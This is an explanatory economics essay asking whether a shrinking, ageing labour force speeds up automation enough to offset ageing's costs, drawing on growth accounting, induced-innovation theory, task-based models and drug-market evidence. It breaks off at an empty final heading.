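# Does a shrinking labour force speed up automation, and can that offset the cost of population ageing?

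## What ageing costs an economy

Population ageing is a rise in the share of older people. It happens when people live longer and have fewer children, and nearly every rich country has seen both. In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich economies, life expectancy has risen by 20 years since 1950, while births per woman have fallen from about 3.4 in the mid-1960s to 1.5, according to Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025). The large generations born after the Second World War are now retiring, and smaller generations are replacing them in the workforce.

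Economists usually count population ageing as a cost, because fewer people produce for a growing number who do not. Some also see a partial remedy in the shortage of workers it creates. When workers become scarce, wages tend to rise, which gives firms more reason to buy machines or software that can do the work, or to pay engineers to invent them. Automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do, might then make up some or all of the output lost to ageing. Governments have begun to hope for this. Jun (2026), in *Korea's dependency ratio to rise from OECD's lowest to highest by 2048*, quotes South Korea's planning and budget minister calling for the use of AI to address population shortfalls. The OECD is more cautious, and the editorial of its 2025 *Employment Outlook* calls AI "by no means a substitute or silver bullet" for missing workers.

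The hopeful view is that labour scarcity speeds up automation, that this automation raises output per worker, and that the rise is large enough to cover the cost of ageing. Labour scarcity here means a fall in the supply of workers, or of one kind of worker, relative to capital and to other workers. Any of these three claims can fail while the others hold. A firm that cannot find staff may close, move abroad or recruit immigrants instead of automating. A supermarket that replaces cashiers with self-service tills has automated, but its customers now do the scanning, so output per hour of effort barely rises. Robots may transform a country's car factories but add only a tenth of a percentage point to national growth when the country needs half a point.

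AI may also spread through an ageing country simply because it is cheap and works well. That would still help pay for pensions, but it would not be evidence that a shortage of workers speeds up automation.

### Ageing and shrinking

The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 people of working age. The total dependency ratio also counts children. Statisticians usually define working age as 15–64 or 20–64. For the same country, the wider range gives a larger working-age population and therefore a lower ratio.

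A population can age without shrinking, as South Korea's did in 2025. Its total population rose by about 10,000, while the number of people aged 15–64 fell by nearly 400,000 and the number aged 65 and over rose by more than 600,000 (이, 2026, *잠재성장률 좌우하는 생산연령인구 비중 70% 밑으로…짙어지는 초고령사회 그늘*). In principle, a population can also shrink without ageing. If a tenth of every age group emigrated, total output would fall by roughly a tenth, but each remaining worker would support as many children and pensioners as before. So shrinking lowers total output, while ageing lowers output per head. Most rich countries face both, in very different proportions.

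Across the OECD, ageing is projected to be a much larger change than the fall in the working-age population. Bassanini and colleagues, using the 20–64 age band and the UN's medium projections, estimate that the working-age population will fall by 8% between 2023 and 2060, while the old-age dependency ratio will rise from 31 to 52. The ratio was 19 in 1980. Countries vary widely. More than a quarter of members are projected to lose over 30% of their working-age population, and South Korea 46%, while Australia, Canada, Israel and Mexico gain.

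The European Commission's *Demographic transformation in the EU* (2026) projects that the EU's population will grow to a peak of 453.3 million in 2029, then fall to 445 million in 2050 and 398.8 million in 2100. The population aged 15–64 is projected to shrink sooner, by an average of 1.2 million people a year between 2025 and 2050, and would shrink by 2.4 million a year without migration. Ruer (2025), an analyst at the think tank Bruegel, finds the sharpest population falls in the east and south, where deaths outnumber births and few migrants arrive, while migration could keep northern and western countries growing. An older Eurostat projection, reported in Millet News' *Eurostat warns of sharp decline in Europe's working-age population*, shows people aged 20–64 falling from 59% of the EU's population in 2022 to 52% in 2070.

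South Korea is the extreme case. Its total dependency ratio is the lowest in the OECD today, at 45.4, but Jun reports that it will be the highest by 2048, at 90.2, and will reach 117.3 by 2070. Almost all of the increase comes from older people. Ageing is further advanced in Japan. Its National Institute of Population and Social Security Research projects that the total population will fall from 126.2 million in 2020 to 87 million in 2070, and the working-age population from 75.1 million to 45.4 million. The number of older people would also fall, from 36 million to 33.7 million. Japan's dependency ratio would keep rising only because the working-age population would shrink much faster.

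China's ratio is still low by comparison. Zang's *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* puts it at 21.7 in 2026, measured against the population aged 15–64, and projects that it will pass 25 by 2029. But China's working-age population peaked in 2014. Weinberg's blog post *China has a major working-age population advantage through at least 2075*, which draws on Our World in Data, puts that population at 983 million now and 745 million in 2050, a fall of about a quarter. The UN's 2024 projections show the total population falling from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

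Such projections deserve little confidence as far out as 2100, because they depend on guesses about future births. They are more reliable for the next twenty years, because nearly everyone who will be working in 2045 is already alive. Even a sudden recovery in births would at first lower the number of workers per dependant. Bassanini and colleagues point out that the extra children would be dependants for 20 to 25 years before they started work.

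### The arithmetic of GDP per head

An accounting identity, true by definition, turns these population figures into a growth problem:

GDP ÷ population = (GDP ÷ working-age population) × (working-age population ÷ population)

GDP per head is output per working-age adult times the working-age share of the population. If the average working-age adult produces 100 units and 60% of people are of working age, GDP per head is 60 units. If that share falls to 50% over 30 years while output per working-age adult stays at 100, GDP per head falls to 50, a loss of one sixth.

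Economists usually do this sum in log points. A log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, and for small changes it is close to 1%. Logs turn multiplication into addition, so growth in GDP per head equals growth in output per working-age adult plus growth in the working-age share. Here the share changes by ln(50/60) = −0.18, a loss of 18 log points. To offset that, output per working-age adult has to rise by 18 log points, from 100 to 120. Over 30 years, that is about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year.

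Those 0.6 points have to come on top of the growth the country would have had anyway. If output per working-age adult was already growing by 1 log point a year, GDP per head would be about 12% higher after 30 years of ageing, compared with 35% higher without ageing. Ageing on this scale need not make people poorer, but it takes away most of the gain they would otherwise have had.

The same sum for actual projections gives very different hurdles.

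| Case | Working-age share | Loss in GDP per head (log points) | Extra growth needed in output per working-age adult (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 30 years | 60% to 50% | 18 | 0.6 |
| EU, 2022–2070, ages 20–64 | 59% to 52% | 13 | 0.3 |
| Japan, 2020–2070, ages 15–64 | 59.5% to 52.1% | 13 | 0.3 |
| South Korea, 2026–2048, ages 15–64 | 68.8% to 52.6% | 27 | 1.2 |

Japan's figure is modest because much of its ageing had already happened by 2020. The remaining demographic change is mostly population decline, which this measure does not capture.

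Bassanini and colleagues further split output per working-age adult into output per employed person and the share of working-age adults who have a job. They find that if output per employed person keeps growing at its 2006–19 pace, annual growth in GDP per head across the OECD falls from 1.0% to 0.6%, and GDP per head is 14% lower by 2060 than it would have been without this slowdown. South Korea and many central and eastern European countries lose at least one percentage point of annual growth, while Ireland and the United States lose almost nothing.

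The 14% is measured against the earlier growth rate, and only part of it comes from a fall in the employed share of the population. Across the OECD, that share falls from 48.1% to 46.2%, which is 4 log points, or about 0.1 points of growth a year. Growth loses the other 0.3 points because the share will no longer be rising, as it was between 2006 and 2019. An automation boost of 0.1 points a year would offset the actual decline, but returning to the old growth rate would take about 0.4 points.

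An ageing country can also make up for lost workers by bringing more people into work. The European Commission's *Long-term labour market implications of demographic changes in the EU* (2026) cites a calculation by the Commission's in-house research centre that if every EU country matched Sweden's rate of labour force participation, the labour force would shrink by 2.8% between 2025 and 2070, against 15.6% at today's rates. That scenario is optimistic, and the Commission expects higher participation among women and older workers to make up only part of the decline. When output per working-age adult rises in an ageing country, automation is only one possible cause, because longer careers and more women in paid work also raise it.

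### Costs outside the identity

The two terms in the identity may not move independently, because ageing could itself change how much each worker produces. The standard measure here is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. To calculate its growth, economists subtract from output growth the growth of labour, weighted by labour's share of national income, and the growth of capital, weighted by the remaining share. Many estimates put the labour share at about 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for capital. If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year while the stock of machines and buildings stays the same, then without TFP growth output falls by 0.6% a year, and output per worker rises by 0.4% because each worker has more equipment. TFP growth of 0.6% a year would hold total output steady. If firms with fewer workers to equip also let their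 capital shrink by 1% a year, output per worker no longer rises, and TFP has to grow by 1% a year to hold output steady.

An ageing workforce could lower TFP in several ways. The best-measured is reduced job mobility. Workers who change employers tend to move to better firms, and older workers change less often. The OECD (2025) estimates that through this channel ageing took 0.13 percentage points a year off productivity growth between 2000 and 2019, a fifth of the hurdle in the worked example. Other channels are harder to quantify. Bassanini and colleagues list a fall in the number of new firms, partly because older people hold on to senior posts and younger ones miss the experience that founders need. They also list older customers' tendency to stick to products they know, which shields established firms from competition. Spending also shifts towards care, where productivity grows slowly.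 However, older societies may save more, which makes investment cheaper, and labour scarcity may push firms to automate. Bassanini and colleagues judge the net effect ambiguous, which seems right on the evidence they review.

Ageing also raises the cost of pensions and health care. In a pay-as-you-go pension system, today's workers pay today's pensions. To cover them, the contribution rate must equal the average pension as a fraction of the average wage, multiplied by the number of pensioners per worker. If, for simplicity, we assume that everyone of working age pays in, everyone over 65 draws a pension, and the pension is half the average wage, the rate is about 16% of wages at the OECD's present ratio of 31 people over 65 per 100 of working age, and 26% at the ratio of 52 projected for 2060.

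Real systems are more complicated, and governments can raise the pension age or cut benefits. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, puts the rise in OECD public spending on pensions and health at 3% of GDP. For the EU, Xinhua's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long decline* (2026) reports that public spending on long-term care will rise from 1.7% of GDP in 2025 to 2.5% in 2070, as the number of people over 50 who may need it grows from 36 million to 48 million. Jun cites a South Korean government forecast that mandatory spending on programmes for older people will rise by 28.7% between 2026 and 2030.

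### Four meanings of "offset"

Economists who write that automation offsets ageing may be referring to GDP per working-age adult, GDP per head, total GDP or the public finances. The amount of automation needed differs for each measure, and South Korea shows how large the differences can be. Xinhua's *S. Korea's elderly population reaches 21.6 pct amid rapid population aging* (2026) puts the number of older people at 11.125 million, which implies a total population of about 51.5 million. The national projection for 2072 in The Korea Times (2025) is 36.2 million, with 45.8% aged 15–64. The working-age population would therefore fall from about 35 million to under 17 million.

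| Measure of offset | What automation must achieve | Extra growth needed in output per working-age adult, 2026–2072 (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per working-age adult | Outweigh any harm ageing does to productivity | Anything above zero |
| GDP per head | Also make up for the lower working-age share | 0.9 |
| Total GDP | Also make up for the smaller population | 1.65 |
| Public finances | Keep contribution rates from rising | No amount is enough if pensions follow wages |

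Automation could add a full percentage point a year to South Korea's growth in output per working-age adult for 46 years, though that would be remarkable. Compared with a South Korea whose population kept a constant size and age but had no such boost, GDP per working-age adult would then be much higher and GDP per head about the same. Total GDP would still be far lower, which matters for carrying the national debt or paying for an army.

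If pensions rise in line with wages, wage growth does nothing to help the pension system. The contribution rate in the simple system above still rises from 16% to around 50%, because the pension remains half the wage and there are about as many pensioners as workers. Growth helps only if the government lets pensions lag behind wages. With pensions frozen at today's purchasing power, wages would have to grow by about 2.7% a year to 2070 to keep the contribution rate at 16%.

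Automation can make this last problem worse. Most pension systems rely on contributions from wages, which machines don't earn. If automation cut the labour share from 0.6 to 0.5, contributions at an unchanged rate would fall by a sixth relative to GDP, and the state would have to tax profits or consumption to make up the difference.

Of the four measures, GDP per working-age adult makes ageing look least costly. Bassanini and colleagues warn that GDP per head also gives too favourable a picture of how living standards will change in an ageing country, because a growing share of GDP goes on health care and pensions just to keep older people as well off as they are. Past findings also depend on the measure used. In the cross-country study summarised in NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), lower birth rates were associated with higher GDP per working-age adult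 but with no significant change in total GDP.

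## When scarce workers make machines pay

Suppose a warehouse packs parcels by hand, and each packer costs it 30,000 a year. A machine that does the work of one packer costs 34,000 a year, counting wear, interest on the purchase price, repairs and electricity, so the warehouse keeps its packers. If packers become scarce and the cost of each rises to 36,000, the machine saves 2,000 a year, and the warehouse buys it even though the machine itself has not improved.

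Scarce labour makes a packing machine worth buying most easily when packers' pay rises relative to other wages, because people also build, install and repair the machines. Suppose a general shortage raises every wage by 20%, and wages make up half of the machine's cost. The machine then costs 37,400 a year, and the packer, at 36,000, is still cheaper. On these figures, all wages would have to rise by about 31% before the machine became cheaper. A country that imports its machines avoids part of this problem, because their price depends partly on foreign wages.

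The same calculation applies to inventing a machine. Suppose an engineering company would have to spend 5 million to develop the first packing machine. When a packer costs 36,000, each machine saves its owner 20,000 over ten years, so the company can add at most 20,000 to its price and must sell 250 machines to recover its money. When a packer costs 40,000, the saving is 60,000 and the company needs to sell only 84. Expensive labour therefore increases the incentive to invent machines as well as to buy them, although a shrinking workforce also leaves fewer packing benches to automate.

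### Hicks, Habakkuk and American machinery

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks gave the classic account of how an economy uses less of an input that has become expensive. Production shifts towards goods that need little of it, firms adopt known methods that were not profitable before, and inventors look for new methods.

Hicks wanted to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour. He doubted that scientific progress naturally produced mostly labour-saving inventions, since physics had also produced radio, his standard example of an invention that saved capital. He argued that Europe's capital had grown faster than its labour force for centuries, making labour relatively expensive, and that a change in relative prices was "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". He called inventions prompted in this way "induced" and all others "autonomous",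 and assumed that the autonomous ones favoured neither labour nor capital.

Hicks then distinguished two kinds of machine. The packing machine would not have paid when a packer cost 30,000, so it only helps the warehouse adjust to a higher wage. But engineers looking for such machines might also find one that costs 25,000 a year, which would have paid even at the old wage if anyone had known about it. He thought such finds were rare. Yet total output can stay level with fewer workers only if the new methods would also have raised output with the old, larger workforce. A full offset in total GDP therefore requires finds like the 25,000 machine, and anyone who expects a full offset has to explain why firms had not already made such finds.

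Thirty years later the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk applied the idea to the nineteenth century, when American factories seemed to use more machinery than British ones. Erwin Rothbarth had suggested in 1946 that this was because land was plentiful in America, so farm work paid well and factories had to match it. Habakkuk called the result "the dearness and inelasticity of American, compared with British, labour" (quoted in Acemoglu 2010, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*). Inelasticity here means that an employer who offered somewhat more pay still found few extra workers. The hypothesis also concerns growth. According to the summary in *Factor Substitution and Labor Productivity Growth in American Manufacturing, 1839–1899* (1972), high wages pushed American firms towards machine-heavy methods, which offered the most room for technical improvement.

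The evidence for this story is weak. Temin (1968), in *Labor Scarcity and the Problem of American Industrial Efficiency in the 1850's*, argued that British visitors' reports were too vague to show whether American factories used the same technology as British ones. Even if the reports had shown that the technology was the same, it would not follow that plentiful land per worker had led to more capital per worker. Farms on new land also need capital, for barns, fences and animals, and if that drives up interest rates, machines become more expensive along with workers.

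Thirtle and Ruttan (1986) survey further doubts in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*. Temin complained that Rothbarth and Habakkuk had failed to distinguish having more machinery per worker from having better machinery. A faster-growing economy also has newer machines on average, whatever its wages. American methods may have owed more to cheap natural resources than to expensive labour. Because the two countries differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

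### Salter's objection

In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter attacked the reasoning itself. He argued that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and does not care which cost falls, so "when labour costs rise, any advance that reduces total cost is welcome" (quoted by Thirtle and Ruttan). He also argued that no input is especially expensive in a competitive market, because firms use more of each one until the last unit costs as much as it brings in.

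Salter was right that firms care about total cost, but the wage still affects how much a given idea saves. Suppose a firm spends 600,000 a year on wages and 400,000 on capital. Its engineers can work on a project that cuts labour needs by 10% or one that cuts capital needs by 15%. Each would save 60,000. If wages rise by 20%, the labour project saves 72,000 and the capital project still saves 60,000. A firm that cares only about total cost now has a reason to choose the labour project. *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* models the inventor's decision in the same way, based on total cost savings less research spending.

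The labour project saves less if the firm has already responded to the higher wage by using existing machines. If it now employs a quarter fewer people, its wage bill is 540,000 and the project saves only 54,000. Hans Binswanger, whose models Thirtle and Ruttan review, found more generally that the direction of research depends on the total amount a firm expects to spend on an input, not just its price. A shortage should therefore encourage invention most where existing machines are poor substitutes for the missing workers.

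William Fellner gave a different answer, based on expectations. If firms learn that labour will stay scarce and wages will keep rising, a labour-saving method becomes more valuable every year they use it. This argument applies particularly well to ageing, because firms can foresee a smaller generation of workers two decades ahead. Syed Ahmad's model does not require foresight. Firms have a research budget large enough to develop one of many possible techniques, and they choose the one that is cheapest at current prices. Part of the disagreement was over definitions, because Salter counted every technique that engineers could design with existing knowledge as already available. He therefore called developing one substitution, while others called it innovation.

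Jon Elster objected that although saving labour helps employers as a group by holding wages down, no single firm can expect to move the market wage. That is true, but the warehouse bought its machine to avoid paying the wage it faced, not to lower wages in general.

So expensive labour can shift research towards saving labour. But firms may not do more research overall, and the economy may not produce more. When engineers move from one project to another, the economy may lose what the first project would have produced.

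### Fewer workers in the standard growth model

The usual starting point for the effect on total output is the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Technology in this model improves at a pace that wages do not affect, so scarcity can work only through the amount of capital. Households save a fixed share of income, their saving pays for new capital, and existing capital wears out at a steady rate. A common choice for the production function, the formula that turns inputs into output, is the Cobb–Douglas form:

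Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital and L is labour. In a competitive economy, the exponents equal the shares of income that go to capital and labour.

Suppose the workforce falls once by 16 log points, or about 15%, and technology stays the same.

| Change in log points | At first | After capital adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | −16 | −16 |
| Capital | 0 | −16 |
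| Total output | −9.6 | −16 |
| Output per worker | +6.4 | 0 |
| Wage | +6.4 | 0 |

Output per worker rises at first, as in the earlier calculation with a fixed capital stock, and wages rise with it. But saving falls along with total output, while existing capital wears out at the same rate, so saving no longer replaces all the capital that wears out. Capital shrinks until each worker has as much equipment as before, and the gain in output per worker disappears. If the workforce keeps shrinking, capital per worker settles above its old level because less saving goes to equipping new workers, but total output still falls.

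Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* that output per worker also rises in the standard model when workers become scarcer. A country whose workers become scarcer and more productive may therefore not have automated anything. Total GDP and the capital stock are better guides to whether it has, because both should fall if the standard model fully explains the change.

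### Which technologies scarcity encourages

Acemoglu asked what happens when technology can respond to a shortage of workers. His answer depends on the marginal product of labour, the extra output that one more worker produces, which sets the wage in a competitive market. Technology is labour-saving ("strongly labor saving" in his terms) if improving it lowers the marginal product of labour, and labour-complementary if improving it has the opposite effect.

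Acemoglu's test for a labour-saving invention is stricter than Hicks's. Hicks would call an invention labour-saving if it raised the marginal product of labour by 2% and that of capital by 5%, because labour's share of income would fall. Acemoglu would call the same invention labour-complementary, because it makes an extra worker more valuable.

An invented factory shows why the distinction matters.

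| Yearly output | With 10 workers | With 8 workers | Added by the last two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| Software that raises all output by 10% | 110 | 92.4 | 17.6 |
| Robot that takes over some workers' tasks | 105 | 92 | 13 |

The software is labour-complementary, since the last two workers add more when the factory has it. It is worth 10 to a factory with ten workers and 8.4 to a factory with eight, so at a cost of 9 a year the factory buys it if it has ten workers but not if it has eight. The robot is labour-saving. It is worth 5 with ten workers and 8 with eight, so at a cost of 7 the factory buys it only after losing two workers.

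The two ways of reading the table always agree. If a technology lowers what the last workers add, then losing those workers raises what the technology adds. Acemoglu proved, for a wide class of production functions, that scarce labour encourages technological progress when technology is labour-saving and discourages it when technology is labour-complementary.

In a Cobb–Douglas economy the second result always holds. The marginal product of labour in the function above is

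0.6 × A × (K/L)^0.4

A higher level of technology, A, raises the marginal product of labour whatever the amounts of capital and labour, so technology is labour-complementary. The incentive to improve technology shrinks along with the workforce, because a 1% improvement in A adds 1% to output, and 1% of a smaller output is worth less. After a 16 log point fall in labour, every improvement is worth 9.6 log points less than before, while the research costs the same. Many growth models use this production function or others with the same property, so in those models fewer workers mean less innovation.

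With other common production functions, technology is labour-saving only in special cases. In one such case, technology makes each worker more effective but firms cannot easily replace workers with capital. A shop with ten tills needs only ten cashiers at a time, and if each cashier works faster, an eleventh adds even less. In Acemoglu's formula, with constant returns to scale and labour earning 60% of income, such technology is labour-saving only if the elasticity of substitution is below 0.4, so that when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise capital per worker by less than 0.4%.

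Automation fits more naturally into a task-based model, which treats production as a list of tasks. Machines do some and people do the rest, and progress means that machines take over more. Acemoglu and colleagues use a simple version in which machines do 50 of 100 tasks and 100 younger workers share the other 50, two to a task. If machines take over ten more tasks, the same workers crowd into 40 tasks, 2.5 to a task. Each extra worker on a task adds less than the last, so the marginal product of labour falls. Automation is labour-saving in this model because it leaves fewer tasks for workers.

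Suppose, for example, that the economy has 150 machines and each task contributes the square root of the number of machines or workers assigned to it.

| Total output | 100 workers | 80 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do 50 tasks | 157.3 | 149.8 |
| Machines do 60 tasks | 158.1 | 151.4 |
| Gain from automating ten more tasks | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Losing a fifth of the workers doubles the reward for automating the extra ten tasks, so a project that was not worth its cost may now go ahead. But output is still well below 157.3, so automation may not make up the lost output even when the incentive to automate is stronger.

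Automation can make up for the loss of workers in some cases. In a numerical example in Acemoglu, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and cuts employment by almost half. The index of automation rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and output, before subtracting the cost of developing the technology, rises by about 3%. But workers in this example receive less than 3% of output, so losing almost half of them would by itself reduce output very little. In a real economy, where workers receive about 60% of output, automation would have to make up for a much larger loss.

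Acemoglu uses a version of his model that runs over time to show how labour-saving technology could fit with the enormous rise in wages over two centuries of mechanisation. In this version, automating a task today also adds to the knowledge that raises all output tomorrow. More automation would lower the wage at any given moment, yet wages still grow from one generation to the next. Acemoglu leaves open whether real technology is labour-saving, an empirical question whose answer may differ between periods. In his model with several industries, the same shortage of workers speeds up progress in some and slows it in others.

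### How much output automation can recover

If Hicks's cheap machine would have raised output before workers became scarce, why was nobody using it? Acemoglu shows that no such machine would go unused in an economy where every firm chooses its own technology, pays the full cost and keeps the full benefit. Firms there already use the methods that give the most output after costs. Scarcity can make them choose different methods, but the change cannot fully make up for the missing workers. By this logic, if the machines in Habakkuk's American factories had been plainly better, and not just better suited to high wages, British factories would have used them too.

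Automation can restore total output only if inventors receive less than their inventions are worth to everyone. In the 2026 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, one company develops the technology and sells the machines that use it. Its profit, before development costs, is at most a quarter of the output that the technology adds. Suppose a new technology would add 100 to output. In the most profitable case, making the machines uses up 25, the company earns 25 and the rest of the economy gains 50. If development costs 40, the company drops the project, even though the economy as a whole would have gained 35. If a shortage of workers raises the added output to 170, the company earns 42.5 and goes ahead. The economy starts with too little automation, and the shortage moves it closer to the right amount.

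GDP in this model depends on capital, younger workers, older workers and the level of automation. Younger workers compete with machines for tasks. Older workers do different work, such as managing, which becomes more valuable with automation. When the number of younger workers changes and the company adjusts its technology, GDP changes according to this formula:

d log Y / d log L = [1 − ε(Lθ)/ε(θθ)] × s(L)

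- d log Y / d log L is the percentage change in GDP, Y, when the number of younger workers, L, changes by 1%, after technology has responded.
- s(L) is the share of GDP that goes to those workers.
- θ is the level of automation.
- ε(Lθ) is the percentage by which the marginal product of labour falls when θ rises by 1%. It is positive if technology is labour-saving.
- ε(θθ) is the percentage by which the marginal product of automation itself falls when θ rises by 1%. It measures how quickly the gains from further automation run out.

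If technology doesn't respond, losing 1% of workers lowers GDP by s(L)%. But the loss also makes automation more profitable, by an amount that rises with ε(Lθ). The company then automates more until the gain from the next step falls to its cost. If ε(θθ) is large, the gain falls quickly and the response is small. The ratio ε(Lθ)/ε(θθ) is therefore the fraction of the direct loss that new technology recovers.

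If labour falls by 16 log points and the labour share is 0.6, the direct loss is 16 × 0.6 = 9.6 log points.

| Ratio ε(Lθ)/ε(θθ) | Recovered by technology (log points) | Change in total GDP (log points) | Change in GDP per worker (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9.6 | +6.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | −4.8 | +11.2 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 0 | +16 |
| 1.5 | 14.4 | +4.8 | +20.8 |

A full offset in total GDP needs a ratio of at least 1. GDP per worker rises in every row, even when technology does not respond, because each remaining worker has more capital. For GDP per head, the ratio needed for a full offset depends on how the whole population changes. If the number of workers falls by 16 log points and the population stays the same, the ratio must again be 1. If the population also falls, by 8 log points, a ratio of about 0.17 is enough. With labour-complementary technology the ratio is negative, and at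 −0.5 total GDP would fall by 14.4 log points.

In the model, automation fully offsets the direct loss only if it greatly increases output as well as replacing workers, and the model gives no reason to expect this. For the economy with 100 tasks, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.1, so automation would recover only about a tenth of the direct loss. The gain is small because machines are only slightly better than workers at the next task to be automated. With half the tasks automated, the ratio in that example stays below 1, the level needed for a full offset, however many machines the economy has. With 80% automated, it can reach 1, but only if each automated task has about seven times as many machines as each remaining task has workers.

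Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a birth rate one percentage point lower reduces the working-age population by about 16 log points after fifty years, but they find no matching fall in GDP. They infer that technology and capital together must have made up roughly 9.6 log points. They do not measure the two elasticities, but their estimates imply a ratio near 1, provided that induced automation, and not something else about countries with low birth rates, explains why GDP did not fall as expected.

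Investment can add to the response to scarce workers. In the standard growth model, firms need less capital when they have fewer workers. In the task-based model, automating more tasks raises the return on capital, so investment rises. If neither GDP nor the capital stock falls as workers become scarce, the standard model alone cannot explain why.

The result also depends on the model's assumption that the number of older workers is fixed. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this a good approximation for about fifty years after births fall, until the smaller generations reach middle age. Older workers then become scarce too, and the theorem that implies more automation when younger workers are scarce now implies less, because automation complements older workers in the model. Countries whose largest generations are now retiring may already be close to that point.

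The 0.6 is also the share that goes to all workers, while L in the model covers only younger ones. If younger workers earn half of all wages, s(L) is 0.3, and the direct loss from a 16 log point fall in their number is 4.8 log points. The figure of 9.6 comes from treating the whole working-age population as one group. The formula is also exact only for small changes. South Korea's projected loss of 46% of its working-age population by 2060 is far too large for it to be exact, and the ratio could change a good deal along the way.

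The model also assumes that innovation uses goods rather than labour. The company pays for new technology out of current output, at a price that doesn't depend on how many young engineers and scientists the country has. If innovation requires these workers and ageing makes them scarce too, new technology becomes harder to produce just as the need for it grows.

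## Workers are also customers

The economics blogger Noah Smith finds it plausible that scarce workers encourage automation, but he doubts that this works in general. In an August 2026 review of work by Acemoglu and colleagues on birth rates and growth, he writes, "Human beings aren't just labor supply; they also create labor demand." A machine is profitable only if customers buy what it makes, and a country with fewer people has fewer customers. A falling population therefore reduces the demand that makes automation profitable, even as it makes workers scarcer.

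Immigrants compete for jobs, but they also rent flats and buy food, and Smith thinks this is probably why immigration typically has almost no effect on wages. By the same logic, a fall in births should not raise wages much, because "babies are not that different from immigrants".

Investment could also explain why immigration has little effect on wages. In the standard growth model, extra workers lower wages only until firms have built extra equipment for them, whatever the newcomers buy. Under either explanation, if a country loses workers and customers together, wages end up roughly where they started, so firms have no lasting new reason to automate.

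But the comparison does not fit retirement, because retired workers are still customers. A retired warehouse packer, for example, still orders parcels. When someone emigrates, the country loses both a worker and a customer. A fall in births reduces the number of customers at once and the number of workers about twenty years later.

### A larger saving on fewer sales

Smith's objection concerns the size of the market, which enters the calculation like this:

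Return to developing a machine = saving per unit × units sold − development cost

Suppose a machine would cost 13 million to develop, and its inventor could collect the whole saving.

| | Saving per unit | Units sold | Total saving | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 1.00 | 12 million | 12 million | −1 million |
| Scarcer workers, same customers | 1.20 | 12 million | 14.4 million | +1.4 million |
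| Scarcer workers, a sixth fewer customers | 1.20 | 10 million | 12 million | −1 million |

The incentive to invent rises only if the saving per unit multiplied by the number of units sold rises. If the saving per unit grows by 20%, a one-sixth fall in sales exactly cancels the gain.

How much the saving grows depends on the technology. When a packer's cost rises 11%, from 36,000 to 40,000, the saving from the packing machine triples, so the inventor could lose two thirds of its sales without being worse off. If higher wages also made the machine more expensive, the saving would still roughly double. For software that cuts the labour in each parcel by a tenth, the same wage rise increases the saving by only 11%, and a 10% fall in the number of parcels cancels the gain. Smith's objection therefore matters more for general improvements than for machines that are only just worth buying.

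The theory of induced automation also covers the loss of customers. In an economy that does not trade, people can spend only what the economy produces. When the economy with 100 tasks lost a fifth of its workers, its output, and so its total income, fell by 5%, but the reward for automating ten more tasks still doubled. That result includes the effect of the smaller market, but it assumes that the number of machines stays the same.

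### Medicines and the baby boom

Economists call the tendency of larger markets to attract more invention the market-size effect. It is hard to measure because good products create their own markets. If a class of medicines has both high sales and many new drugs, the sales may have attracted the research, or they may be a result of it.

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn got round this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boom. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a late-1990s household survey to calculate the share of income each age group spent on each category. They then multiplied these fixed shares by each age group's total income between 1970 and 2000. Measured this way, a market grows only when the people who typically use its drugs become more numerous or richer. A successful new drug cannot enlarge it, except slightly by helping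 its users live longer.

As the baby boomers moved from youth into middle age, drug companies brought out fewer new drugs for the young and more for the middle-aged. A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, not counting generics (copies of existing drugs). The effect was about as large for drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market.

The effect is surprisingly large, because the paper's model predicts an increase of only 1%. Acemoglu and Linn offer an explanation based on a separate survey of doctors. When the potential market grew by 1%, actual use of the drugs grew by about 4%, so the number of new drugs may have risen in line with actual sales. Their rough dollar calculation also looks reasonable. A market 2.5% larger would add about $1.5 billion in sales over fifteen years and attract about one more drug, which would cost around $800 million to bring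 to market.

Companies also seem to look ahead. The number of new drugs with new ingredients responded somewhat more to the market five years later than to the current one. Since research typically begins 10 to 15 years before approval, Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies respond to population changes 10 to 20 years in advance. Companies could presumably foresee a smaller generation of customers as early as a smaller generation of workers.

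The 4% estimate compares one category with another, so it shows which drugs companies choose to develop, not how many they develop in total. This is its most important limitation when applied to a shrinking population. In a footnote, Acemoglu and Linn stop adjusting for changes common to all categories and find that a 1% larger market goes with only 0.2% more new drugs. Other changes over the period affect that figure too, so it is a poor guide to the true effect on total research. Still, it suggests that a smaller market might redirect research much more than it reduces it.

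There are other reasons for caution. Patents did not respond significantly to the American market, though they did respond to the combined market of the rich countries. The estimates are not statistically significant when antibiotics are excluded. Drug companies may also be unusually good at choosing what to research.

Prices can also redirect invention. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of air conditioners sold by Sears, the American retailer. Between 1960 and 1980 the air conditioners became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s their cost barely changed but they became much more efficient, which the study attributes to higher energy prices.

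### Customers who no longer work

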